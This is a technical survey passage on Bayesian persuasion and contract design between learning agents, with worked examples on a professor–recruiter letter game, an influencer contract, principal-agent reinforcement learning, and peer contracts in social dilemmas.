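W(s, a) is the sender's expected long-run reward once the receiver has taken action a in state s, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the sender's parameters. The term with φ is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes a message more likely if good results tend to follow it. The term with π adds the effect of how a small change in the message changes the receiver's choice of action. The sender can calculate this term only if it has access to the receiver's policy during training and the messages can vary smoothly.

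If the receiver's policy is fixed and the messages come from a finite list, the receiver is just part of the sender's environment, and the ordinary gradient is right on average. Lin and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call this gradient biased for leaving out the receiver's response. It does omit the sender's influence on how the receiver learns, but they leave most of that influence to future work. The case for adding a term for the receiver's response thus rests on the experiments.

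Their other remedy changes the obedience constraint. A learner that gets direct recommendations tends either to follow them or to dismiss them altogether, and one bad recommendation can be hard to forgive. Lin and colleagues therefore let messages carry information, such as the location of an apple, and require for every pair of messages σ and σ′ that

Σ d(s) × φ(σ | s, o) × Σ [π(a | o, σ) − π(a | o, σ′)] × W_R(s, a) ≥ 0

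where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions, d(s) is how often play visits state s, and W_R is the receiver's long-run reward. When the sender sends σ, the receiver must do at least as well by reacting to σ as it would by reacting as if it had received σ′. During training, the sender pays a penalty in its objective whenever it violates this condition, with a weight λ that the experimenters choose. (The penalty is only a term in the sender's training; the receiver doesn't collect it.)

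Babbling satisfies these constraints because a receiver that ignores messages reacts the same way to all of them, which makes the left-hand side zero. Lin and colleagues suggest also requiring the left-hand side to exceed a small positive margin ε, which rules out babbling.

### What the trained senders did

Lin and colleagues tested several methods on the letter game, with at least 15 random seeds for each.

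| Training method | Outcome | Professor's reward in theory | Recruiter's reward in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or signalling gradient, no constraints | Babbling | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL, a method for cooperative agents | Full disclosure | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Either gradient with obedience constraints | Close to the best committed rule | just under 2/3 | just above 0 |

DIAL trains the sender only on feedback from the receiver's reward, so its sender unsurprisingly tells the truth. The constraints accounted for the whole difference in the self-interested professor's results, and the signalling gradient had no effect. The game has a single decision, and Lin and colleagues expected the gradient to matter more when actions have lasting effects.

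The test used grids of 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 cells. The sender wants the receiver to reach a red apple, while the receiver wants a green one and can see only its own position. Each episode lasts 50 steps. On the smaller grid, an apple is worth 20 points, and each agent loses points at every step according to the receiver's distance from that agent's preferred apple. The sender needed the signalling gradient to succeed. It earned less when the receiver could also see the green apple, which matches the pattern in the formula for p_min.

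Lin and colleagues present their method as removing the assumption of commitment. The sender no longer announces a policy, but the penalty has much the same effect as commitment, since it stops the sender from pursuing its own reward at the expense of credibility. They measured honesty as the difference between the probabilities of sending a given message for a strong student and for a weak one. It is 1 under full disclosure and 1/2 under the professor's best rule. Honesty rose with both λ and ε, and levelled off once λ passed 3.75 or ε passed 0.15, by which point the sender was very honest. Whoever sets λ and ε therefore largely decides how the agents share the surplus.

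It is also unclear how well a trained sender would persuade a receiver it had not trained with. Lin and colleagues argue that the receiver in training is only a stand-in, and that the sender should be able to persuade any rational receiver afterwards. But the professor used message 1 for strong students in some of their runs and message 0 in others, so a recruiter trained on one code would misread a professor using the other until it learned the new code.

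### Receivers that plan ahead

In the basic model, the receiver cares only about its current reward. A reinforcement learner usually counts future rewards too, which gives it a reason to disobey good advice. Lin and colleagues point out that a far-sighted recruiter could refuse to hire anyone, even when hiring would benefit it immediately, to push the professor into being more honest. If the recruiter could commit to hiring only under full disclosure, the professor would get only 1/3. Lin, Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of a sender's leverage comes from making the first offer, and that having the information gives it much less leverage when the receiver can bargain.

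Even if the receiver never bargains, the sender's earnings can depend on whether the receiver plans ahead. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three locations. At the first, the receiver earns a reward by choosing correctly between two actions, and only the sender knows which is correct. Either action takes the receiver to the second location, where it can go back or move on to the third, where the sender wants it. If the sender fully discloses what it knows at the first location, a short-sighted receiver collects the reward and moves on to the third, and the sender earns 6. A far-sighted receiver keeps going back for more advice, and the sender earns only 4/3. With no advice, the receiver never sets out, and the sender earns nothing.

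The sender can respond by giving worse advice, so the receiver gains less by going back. In Gan and colleagues' example, the sender names the better action 10 per cent of the time and picks at random otherwise. A threat works better: the sender gives perfect advice at the first location, recommends moving on from the second, and stops advising for good if the receiver disobeys. The receiver must then choose between following the advice and never getting any again. But carrying out the threat would also hurt the sender, so the sender must be able to commit to it.

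Gan and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find the sender's best policy when the receiver is short-sighted. When the receiver is far-sighted, even getting reasonably close to the best policy is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no method that stays fast as problems grow. This hardness result applies to policies whose messages depend only on the current state. Gan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using threats. They can efficiently compute a threat-based policy that earns as much as the sender could get from a receiver that plans ahead but never expects further advice, though it isn't always the best policy available.

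Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, argue for policies with memory, and prove that a policy that ignores history sometimes earns the sender strictly less. If a receiver followed advice and so passed up a good opportunity, the sender must compensate it later, but the sender can steer more aggressively if the receiver gave up nothing. A policy without memory has to treat these cases alike. Storing the full history is impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. Their policies therefore keep only one number, a promised minimum for the receiver's future reward, which the sender updates after each step and must honour. For games of fixed length, they can efficiently compute a policy that earns the sender at least as much as the best policy that the receiver loses nothing by obeying,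 provided the receiver will tolerate a small loss.

*Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by assuming a stream of receivers who each act once, such as drivers on a ride-sharing platform. Only the platform plans for the long run. It starts without knowing how likely each state is or how actions change the environment, and it has to keep its advice persuasive while it learns. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of the rewards of untried policies, which encourages exploration. It also allows for error in its estimate of the probabilities, so that a small mistake doesn't make its advice unpersuasive, as happened to the mistaken professor. Its regret, here the total shortfall against the best policy in hindsight, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. A hundred times as many episodes therefore cut the average shortfall per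 episode to about a tenth.

### Receivers with their own sources

A receiver may also know things that the sender can't see. Suppose the recruiter interviews every student, and strong students pass four times in five while weak ones pass once in five. Without letters, the recruiter now hires everyone who passes and earns 2/15 of a point per student, while the professor earns 0.40. Fully disclosing each student's strength would lower the professor's reward to about 0.33. The professor does best, earning about 0.47, by using two letters: a glowing one that gets a student hired even after a failed interview, and a lukewarm one that gets a student hired only after a pass. The letters therefore add only 0.07 to the professor's reward, compared with 0.67 when the recruiter had no interview. The recruiter again earns only what it would without letters, but this is now 2/15 instead of zero.

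This calculation requires the professor to know how reliable the interviews are. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) shows how a sender can learn this by watching only what the receiver does. In its example, a marketing platform's customers also read an outside review site. The platform varies its messages to make the product look gradually better or worse. For each review a customer might have read, there is a point at which the customer's decision flips, and the share of customers who buy jumps there. The platform infers from the jump's position how much persuasion those customers need, and from its size how common they are. After this exploration phase, the platform commits permanently to one policy.

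The method's regret grows as the number of rounds to the power of 3/4, so cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for Wu and colleagues' algorithm. It also requires a receiver with only two actions and an outside source that never changes, and calculating the final policy can take exponential time. Still, it isn't obvious that any such method should exist. Vurankaya and Topcu note that other researchers have proved this kind of learning generally impossible in a closely related game, where a leader sees only the actions of followers of unknown type. In the signalling game, the sender also sees the state, which gives it a clue to what the receiver has read.

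The receiver's private information can also concern its own preferences. In *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026), the sender faces receivers of several types. After each round, it learns either the receiver's type or only the receiver's action. Each message contains a separate recommendation for every type, so two actions and ten types give 1,024 possible messages.

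## How do payments and contracts steer a learning agent?

Payments can steer even a receiver that ignores every message, but the sender has to choose what to pay for. A brand that hires an influencer can count the sales that follow a post, but it can't see how much work went into the post, and a careful post sometimes sells little. Economists call this the hidden-action problem. The sender has to pay for outcomes, and the receiver chooses its effort in response.

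*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a numerical example that fits this case well, in which a brand (the sender) pays an influencer (the receiver).

| Influencer's action | Cost to influencer | Chance of no sales (worth 0) | Chance of few sales (worth 1) | Chance of many sales (worth 7) | Average value to brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
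| No post | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick post | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Careful post | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

A contract promises a payment t(o) for each outcome o. If q(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and c(a) is the cost of that action, the influencer will choose a only if, for every alternative a′,

Σ q(o | a) × t(o) − c(a) ≥ Σ q(o | a′) × t(o) − c(a′), summing over all outcomes o

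This best-response condition plays the same role as the obedience constraint in signalling, except that payments replace messages. When the agent is indifferent between actions, it again chooses the one the sender prefers.

If the brand could see the influencer's effort, it would pay 2 for a careful post and keep 4. Since it can't, its best contract pays 3 for many sales and nothing otherwise. The influencer then expects 3 × 5/6 − 2 = 0.5 from a careful post and 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.5 from a quick one, so it is just willing to be careful. The brand pays 2.5 on average and keeps 3.5. Because the brand can't see its effort, the influencer earns 0.5 more than its outside option of zero.

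The influencer keeps that 0.5 because of limited liability, the rule that no payment can be negative. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) points out that without this rule, the sender could sell the project to the receiver. The influencer would pay the brand just under 4 in advance and keep all the revenue, so it would choose the careful post for its own benefit. The brand would get almost the whole surplus. But one time in six, the influencer would have paid nearly 4 and put in effort worth 2 for sales worth 1. Many receivers couldn't afford that risk, and some start with no money.

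### The case for a fixed share

A linear contract pays the influencer a share α of the brand's earnings, so the influencer chooses the action with the highest α × (average value) − cost. It makes a quick post once α reaches 1/4 and a careful one once α reaches 1/2. The brand earns 3 at either of these shares, compared with 3.5 under the bonus for many sales.

The bonus requires much more exact knowledge, though. Suppose the influencer has a trick, unknown to the brand, that costs nothing and brings in many sales slightly more than one time in six, but otherwise sells nothing. The trick pays the influencer a little over 0.5 on average, so the influencer will stop making careful posts. The brand's average earnings fall to about (7 − 3)/6 = 0.67.

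A share limits this kind of damage. Let u be the most the influencer can earn from the actions the brand knows about. Anything else it chooses must earn it at least u, so α times the brand's revenue must be at least u. The brand keeps the remaining share, which is at least

(1 − α)/α × u

Carroll proved in 2015 that if the sender knows only some of the receiver's actions and wants the best guaranteed profit, no contract beats the best linear one. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) attributes this result to the link a linear contract creates between the two payoffs. The theorem assumes limited liability, that both agents care only about average earnings, that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour, and that at least one known action is worth more than it costs.

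| Contract | Brand earns if there are no unknown actions | Brand's guaranteed minimum if there may be some |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 25% | 3 | 0 |
| Share of 50% | 3 | 1 |
| Share of about 58% | 2.54 | 1.07 |
| Bonus of 3 for many sales | 3.5 | 0.67 |

Shares of 25 and 50 per cent look equally good to the brand if it ignores actions it doesn't know the influencer can take. But at 25 per cent, the influencer gains nothing from a quick post, so it could switch to one of those unknown actions even if that action is nearly worthless.

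A sender with good information may give up a lot by using a linear contract to guarantee a minimum payoff. Dütting and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the best contract earns *n* times as much as the best linear one, where *n* is the number of actions the receiver can choose from. A gap this large requires theactions' costs and values to vary enormously. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (2022) shows that linear contracts come close to the best possible when the sender is uncertain enough about the receiver's costs.

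A sender can also learn a good fixed share by trial and error more easily than a separate payment for every outcome. In the influencer example, a share of 51 per cent, slightly more than necessary, earns the brand 2.94 instead of 3. A share of 49 per cent produces only a quick post and earns it 2.04. The brand therefore loses little by paying slightly too much to protect itself. With a separate payment for every outcome, it's much harder to tell which changes are safe. Dütting and colleagues cite results showing that, with a linear contract, cutting the sender's average shortfall to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. With general contracts and three possible outcomes, it can take at least 100,000 times as many, and each further outcome multiplies that figure by ten. These results assume that only the sender is learning and that the receiver responds perfectly to every offer.

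### A new contract in every state

Most learning agents make a long series of decisions, and a payment that works in one state may be wasteful in another. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the sender offer the receiver a new contract b in every state s. The receiver sees the contract and chooses an action a, which the sender can't see. The action leads to an outcome o, which determines the payment and influences the next state:

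receiver's reward = r(s, a) + b(o)

sender's reward = R(s, o) − b(o)

Payments go only from sender to receiver and can't be negative. Both agents care about future rewards, so the receiver weighs the current payment against the contracts it expects later.

To find good policies for both agents, Ivanov and colleagues optimise each in turn. They start with any contract policy, such as never paying. In each round, they work out the receiver's best policy given the contracts it expects in future, then the sender's best contracts against that receiver. A task of T steps takes at most T + 1 rounds. The first round gives the right contracts for the last step, because there is no future to predict there. In the second round the receiver predicts those contracts correctly, which makes the contracts one step earlier right as well, and each later round does the same for the step before.

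The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that neither agent could do better by changing its policy, starting from any state, including states that play never reaches. The T + 1 guarantee holds only if the task has a fixed end. Without one, the alternation may never converge if the receiver's actions are hidden.

In a two-step example, the receiver can make an effort at each step, which costs 0.8 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or do nothing, which is free and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Each success is worth 14/9 to the sender. The sender offers 1 per success, which gives the receiver an expected 0.1 per step whether or not it makes the effort. If the receiver makes the effort at both steps, the sender expects to earn 1 in total and the receiver 0.2.

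The sender could earn slightly more by threatening to pay nothing at the second step if the first one fails. The receiver then has more to lose from a failure, so the sender needs to offer only 0.9 for the first success. The sender's earnings rise to 1.04, but the receiver's fall to 0.1, and the total falls from 1.2 to 1.14. A receiver that makes the effort still fails one time in ten, and if the sender then carries out the threat, both agents lose the gains from the second step. The sender must therefore be able to commit to hurting itself, as with the threats to withhold advice in Gan and colleagues' work. Ivanov and colleagues rule out such threats, partly because a learning receiver is bound to make mistakes while it explores.

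The problem is much easier if the sender can see the receiver's actions. The sender then pays exactly what the receiver gives up by doing as the sender wants (0.8 per effort in this example) and gains nothing from threats.

### Training the sender and testing it

In larger tasks, nobody can calculate the two policies exactly, so Ivanov and colleagues train neural networks to estimate them. The sender's network estimates how much the sender would earn by getting the receiver to take each action. The receiver's network estimates what each action is worth to the receiver apart from the immediate payment. A linear program then finds the cheapest contract that makes the receiver willing to take the sender's preferred action. To compute the contract this way, the sender needs access to the receiver's network.

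Agents with different owners wouldn't realistically have that access, so after training, the experimenters freeze the sender's policy and test it on a receiver the sender can't inspect. They first tried this on three randomly generated decision trees with 1,023 states each, using a test receiver that always responded perfectly. The sender earned within about 2 per cent of the theoretical best, even though it picked the right action to pay for in only about 90 per cent of states. Most of its mistakes were therefore probably in states that rarely came up or mattered little.

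The cheapest contract leaves the receiver indifferent between the intended action and another, as the professor's best letter-writing rule does, so a small error in the sender's estimates can sharply reduce the sender's earnings. Ivanov and colleagues address this by "nudging", or paying slightly more than the minimum so that the receiver clearly prefers the intended action. If the sender's estimate of each action's value could be off by up to E, a margin of 2E is enough, because the two estimates being compared could be wrong in opposite directions.

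Nudging costs more when outcomes are weak evidence of the action. In the two-step example, effort raises the chance of success by 80 percentage points. To make effort 0.08 better than doing nothing, the sender must raise the payment for success by 0.1, which costs it 0.09 on average. If effort raised the chance of success by only 10 points, the sender would have to raise the payment by 0.8 to create the same margin.

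### Paying several receivers at once

When a sender pays several receivers, each one's best action can depend on what the others do. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, use these payoffs, with player A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
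|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns each player 1 point more whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated.

Suppose an outside sender wants cooperation and offers each player 1 point if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because each player gets 0 and can't do better by defecting. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player that cooperates alone gets −3 instead of −2. Two learners that start out defecting could therefore keep defecting. The sender can avoid this by paying each player 1 point for cooperating, whatever the other does. Cooperating is then never worse than defecting, and a slightly larger payment makes it strictly better. If both cooperate, the sender spends about 2 points in total. Ivanov and colleagues make this argument with slightly different payoffs.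 They design their contracts for several receivers so that following the sender's recommendation is each receiver's best choice, whatever the others do.

They tested these contracts in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps and collect red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Their total reward is highest when each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish learners take them anyway. The sender is outside the game. At every step, it recommends a move to each player and pays those that follow the recommendation. Its main goal is a high total reward for the players, and its secondary goal is to keep its payments low.

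During training, the sender found recommendations that matched the total reward of two fully cooperative players, and paid out just over 30 per cent of that total. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new, selfish players from scratch under the sender's contracts. The total reward and the sender's payments stayed close to the training results. The new players followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90 per cent of states, and most of their departures were in states where the choice made little difference.

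Ivanov and colleagues compared the learned contracts with a simple hand-written rule that pays each player a fixed fraction of whatever the other player earns. They set the fraction so that total payments were the same under both. The rule still produced a significantly lower total reward, because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

Results were less favourable in a smaller version of the game, with a 3 × 3 grid and 20 steps. The sender again estimated that it would need about 30 per cent of the total reward, but the new players fell short of full cooperation and did no better than under the hand-written rule. They kept finding policies that earned them 5 to 10 per cent more than following the recommendations. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the cause was a training shortcut, which assumed that each player either follows the sender throughout or ignores it throughout.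 When the researchers added extra payments worth 10 per cent of the total reward, the new players reached full cooperation, while the hand-written rule still fell short with the same increase in its budget.

The sender's objective weighted its payments only a tenth as much as the players' rewards, so these experiments measure how little a well-meaning sender can pay to produce cooperation, but not what a sender could earn for itself. The receivers were also alike, while real ones may differ. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) studies how to treat receivers of different types fairly.

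### Contracts between peers

Agents in a social dilemma can sometimes pay each other instead of relying on an outside sender with money to spend. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), the players make binding contracts with each other. Before play starts, one player proposes a contract, and each of the others accepts or vetoes it. If everyone accepts, they play with the rewards as altered by the contract. If anyone vetoes it, they play the original game. The proposer acts as the sender but also plays the game. Payments can go in any direction between the players, but they always add up to zero.

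In their Prisoner's Dilemma example, the contract makes a player that defects pay 1.5 points to the other. With the payoffs above, the game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| A defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If both defect, the two fines cancel out. Cooperating is now better by half a point whatever the other player does, and any fine above 1 would also make it the better choice. When both players cooperate, nobody pays anything. The outside sender had to spend about 2 points to get the same behaviour, because under limited liability it could reward players but not fine them.

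Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result. In any game where all the players can see the full state, if the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts produces the highest possible total reward. The contracts must be able to depend on everything the players do, and to include fines large enough to deter any departure from the agreed plan. The result also needs a single proposer and can fail when there are several. (*CoopEval* (2026), a test of language-model agents, deals with several proposals by having the agents vote on which contract to use.)

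The proof works out the most the proposer can earn. Let W be the highest total reward the players could achieve together, and let uᵢ be player i's outside option, which is what it would earn in the original game. Payments between players cancel out, so no contract can raise the total above W. Each of the other players will veto a contract that gives it less than uᵢ. The proposer therefore can't earn more than

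W − Σ uᵢ, summing over all the other players

The proposer can reach this limit with a two-part contract. The first part fines any player that departs from the plan that achieves W. The second is a signing payment from each player to the proposer. If player i would earn vᵢ under the plan, it pays vᵢ − uᵢ, which leaves it with exactly uᵢ. If vᵢ − uᵢ is negative, the proposer pays player i instead. A player left with exactly uᵢ might veto the contract, but the proposer could prevent this by lowering the signing payment very slightly.

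The proposer can secure its limit, so it will accept nothing less in equilibrium. It can earn that much only if the total reward is W and every other player gets exactly its outside option. The outcome is therefore the best for the group, and the other players gain nothing from it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, W is −2 and the other player's outside option is −2, so the proposer can earn 0. With only the 1.5-point fine, each player would earn −1. If the proposer also requires the other player to pay it 1 point on signing, the proposer earns 0 and the other player earns −2, which is what the other player would earn if both defected. The contract creates a surplus of 2 points, and the proposer gets all of it. Under committed signalling, the professor likewise left the recruiter with only its outside option.

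### What the peers learned

The theorem allows contracts of any complexity, but learners would struggle to search through all of them. In their experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues therefore write the payment conditions by hand, and the agents choose only the amount. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river instead of picking fruit. The contract makes the others pay an agent for the waste it removes. In Harvest, apples regrow more slowly when few are left nearby, so the contract makes an agent that picks from a sparse patch pay the others.

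In both games, groups that could sign contracts earned more in total than groups of independent learners that could not. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024) presents a later version of this work, again with simulations of pollution and shared resources as well as traffic.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the theorem. They show that learners can negotiate a useful price once somebody has identified the behaviour that needs one. Writing the Harvest contract, for example, required knowing that sparse patches matter. Ivanov and colleagues' sender learns for itself when to pay, which is harder but requires less knowledge of the game. Their hand-written rule adapts Christoffersen and colleagues' approach to the Coin Game by having an outside sender supply the money and by not tying payments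 to any particular behaviour. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well a carefully written contract between the players would have done.

### Gifts and learned incentives

Peers can also transfer reward to each other without a contract. In gifting, each agent has an extra action that gives some of its reward to another agent. The gift is unconditional, so the other agent has no reason to change its behaviour. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that gives loses the amount it gives, and the other player still earns 1 point more by defecting. Christoffersen and colleagues note that gifts can't change a game's equilibria. A gift could matter over many rounds if agents came to expect something in return, but they would have to learn this connection, whereas a contract states it explicitly.

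Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents, or LIO, makes the payments conditional. Each agent learns a function that determines how much reward to give the others based on their actions. As Altmann and colleagues write out its payoffs, these incentives add to the receiver's reward without an equal deduction from the giver's, so LIO doesn't simply move reward between agents as a contract does. The giver can also change its incentives at any time, while a contract binds both sides. (A sender can change its payments over time to exploit the way a receiver learns, but LIO's usual purpose is cooperation.)

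The right size for an incentive depends on the size of the rewards. If all the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma doubled, a player facing a cooperator would gain 2 points by defecting, and a fine of 1.5 would no longer deter it. Altmann and colleagues tested how much this matters for several kinds of incentives between peers. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, two- and four-player versions of the Coin Game, and 12-player Harvest, and ran each method 20 times. In different tests, the rewards grew fivefold during training, shrank to about 2 per cent of their original size, jumped in steps, or rose and fell.

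LIO coped with every change in the four-player Coin Game but cooperated significantly less in the other games. MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, did about as well as any method while rewards stayed the same. When the rewards changed, it maintained cooperation only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards. In some of the other cases, it did worse than agents with no incentives at all.

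Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, has no fixed amounts. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reported one, and both agents adjust their rewards by that difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that keeps defecting against a cooperator ends up swapping payoffs with it, so the defector gets −3 and the cooperator gets 0. This has the same effect as a contract with a fine of 3 points, except that the fine grows and shrinks with the rewards. In tests, DRIVE sustained cooperation through nearly all the reward changes, faltering briefly when the rewards came close to zero.

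DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards truthfully and accepting the adjustments, but it does not enforce either. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could penalise agents that had done nothing wrong. If every agent stopped taking part, the payments would disappear and mutual defection could return.

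## When does a contract earn the sender more than signalling?

If the receiver is free to refuse, no arrangement can earn the sender more than

W − U0

where W is the highest total reward the two agents could achieve together and U0 is the receiver's outside option. This is the limit that applied to a player proposing a contract to its peers, and it applies to signalling too, which is simply an arrangement without payments. To reach the limit, the sender must get the receiver to take the actions that create the highest total reward, while leaving the receiver with only its outside option. A contract can earn more than signalling only when signalling can't do both.

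### Changing the cost of a bad hire

We can see when this happens in the letter game by varying L, the recruiter's loss from hiring a weak student. For any L of 1/2 or more, the outside option is still zero. A strong hire still creates 2 points in total, while a weak one creates 1 − L. So if L is below 1, the total is highest when the recruiter hires everyone, and if L is above 1, it is highest when the recruiter hires only strong students.

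Under committed signalling, nobody pays anybody. The professor again recommends every strong student and the largest fraction of weak ones that the recruiter will tolerate, which is now 1/(2L), and so earns

1/3 + (2/3) × 1/(2L) = 1/3 + 1/(3L)

The professor could instead pay the recruiter to hire everyone, without giving it any information. The recruiter would lose (2L − 1)/3 per student, so the professor has to pay that much and keeps

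1 − (2L − 1)/3 = (4 − 2L)/3

The recruiter could instead pay the professor for full disclosure. It would then hire only strong students, earning 1/3 per student, and would pay up to that amount for the information. At the maximum price, the professor would earn 2/3 per student whatever L is, with 1/3 from the hires and 1/3 from the payment.

The table compares the three. These figures are direct calculations from the game's payoffs, not results from a published study.

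| Loss L from a weak hire | Committed signalling | Professor pays for every hire | Recruiter pays for full disclosure | Limit, W − U0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −2.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At L = 0.75, a professor who only signals can recommend just two thirds of the weak students. Hiring the rest would add 0.25 points per student to the combined reward, but the recruiter would refuse because it would bear the loss. If the professor pays the recruiter 1/6 per student to cover that loss, the recruiter can hire them all, and the professor's earnings after paying rise from 0.78 to 0.83.

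At L = 2, the signalling professor recommends a quarter of the weak students. The professor gains 1 point from each of those hires and the recruiter loses 2, so this is a wasteful way to take value. By charging a price instead, the professor takes the same value without the waste and earns 0.67 rather than 0.50.

At L = 1, a weak hire transfers one point from the employer to the professor, just as a payment would. Signalling therefore already earns the professor the whole surplus, and no contract can earn more.

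Charging the recruiter can add much more to the professor's earnings than paying the recruiter can. For L between 1/2 and 1, paying earns the professor at most about 0.06 more than signalling. For L above 1, charging earns (1 − 1/L)/3 more than signalling, which approaches 1/3 as the loss from a bad hire grows.

Paying for every hire also doesn't require a commitment to a signalling policy. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies senders that can commit to payments but not to messages. The payments can depend on the receiver's action and on the state, once it has been verified, as when a shopkeeper promises a refund on a faulty product. Geffner proves that such a sender can secure the total reward from the best single action, taken in every state, minus what the receiver would earn without information. This holds even in the equilibrium that is worst for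 the sender.

In the letter game, hiring everyone is the best single action for L up to 2, so the professor can secure (4 − 2L)/3. No arrangement could earn more than this for L up to 1. At L = 1.5, it is only 0.33, compared with 0.56 from committed signalling.

### The share that makes full disclosure worthwhile

In the contracts that Sreenivas and Larson study, the receiver pays a share c of its reward for advice, and the sender announces c together with p, its probability of giving the advice that is best for the receiver. If the receiver accepts and follows the advice, the sender expects

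p × (V_SR + c × V_RR) + (1 − p) × (V_SS + c × V_RS)

V_RR and V_RS are the receiver's earnings, as before. V_SR is what the sender earns when the receiver follows the policy that is best for the receiver, and V_SS is what the sender earns when the receiver follows the policy that is best for the sender.

Moving from p = 0 to p = 1 costs the sender V_SS − V_SR of its own reward. It also raises the receiver's reward by V_RR − V_RS, of which the sender collects a share c. The sender breaks even at

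ĉ = (V_SS − V_SR) / (V_RR − V_RS)

Above this threshold the sender prefers full disclosure. Below it, the sender prefers the lowest p that the receiver will accept, as it did without payments.

In the letter game, V_SS is 1, V_SR and V_RR are both 1/3, and V_RS is (1 − 2L)/3. The threshold is therefore

ĉ = (2/3) / (2L/3) = 1/L

The recruiter shares its losses as well as its gains with the professor, so a weak hire earns the professor 1 − cL, which is negative when c is above 1/L. At L = 2, a professor with a 60 per cent share would gain 1 point from a weak hire and lose 1.2.

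When the share c is exactly 1/L, full disclosure earns the professor 1/3 + 1/(3L), the same as committed signalling. A higher share earns more: at L = 2, the professor earns 0.60 with a share of 80 per cent and almost 0.67 with a share just under 100 per cent. If the share is below 1/L, the professor goes back to recommending some weak students. The recruiter then earns nothing on average, so the professor's share is worth nothing.

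At L = 1, the threshold is 1. Sreenivas and Larson tested contracts only in this version of the letter game, but L = 1 is the only value above 1/2 at which no contract can beat signalling. For L below 1, the threshold is above 1, so no share below 100 per cent makes full disclosure the professor's best choice. With a share of exactly 100 per cent, the professor collects all the recruiter's gains and covers all its losses, so the recruiter no longer cares whom it hires. At L = 0.75, the professor could then recommend everyone and earn 0.83. This works because the professor is paying the recruiter on average.

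We can also estimate the threshold for the grid game from the scores Sreenivas and Larson report for a receiver that sees one cell in each direction. At 60 degrees, where the sender values both apples and diamonds, ĉ is about 0.7. At 90 degrees, where it values only diamonds, ĉ is about 1.1. At 180 degrees, the sender loses exactly what the receiver gains from each apple, so ĉ is 1. A price should therefore lead to honest advice only when the agents' interests are already fairly close.

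Sreenivas and Larson simplify their derivation by subtracting the outside option from all the receiver's scores. This leaves ĉ unchanged, because ĉ depends only on differences between scores, but it affects whether the receiver accepts, because the contract takes a share of the whole reward and not just of the improvement. A receiver offered full disclosure should accept only if (1 − c) × V_RR is at least U0, so a capable receiver may refuse a contract that takes well under 100 per cent of its reward.

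### Adding payments to recommendations

The letter game is small enough to compare the contracts one by one. For the general problem of combining recommendations with payments for following them, Dughmi and colleagues show that the sender can make any rule acceptable by paying enough. In the notation of the obedience constraint, the average payment attached to action a must be at least

T(a) = the largest value, over all alternatives a′, of Σ μ(s) × φ(a | s) × [r(s, a′) − r(s, a)]

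This is the most the receiver could gain by ignoring the recommendation, averaged over all rounds, including those in which the sender recommends something else. For a professor who recommends everyone, it is (2L − 1)/3, the same payment as before. If T(a) is negative, the receiver strictly prefers to follow the advice, and the sender could in principle charge for it.

The remaining problem is to choose the rule. One might expect the sender to recommend whichever action has the highest total reward, s + r, where s is the sender's reward and r the receiver's. Dughmi and colleagues show that this is wrong in their model. With two actions and payments allowed in either direction, the best rule recommends the action with the highest

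s + 2r

With n actions that look identical in advance, it recommends the action with the highest

s + n/(n − 1) × r

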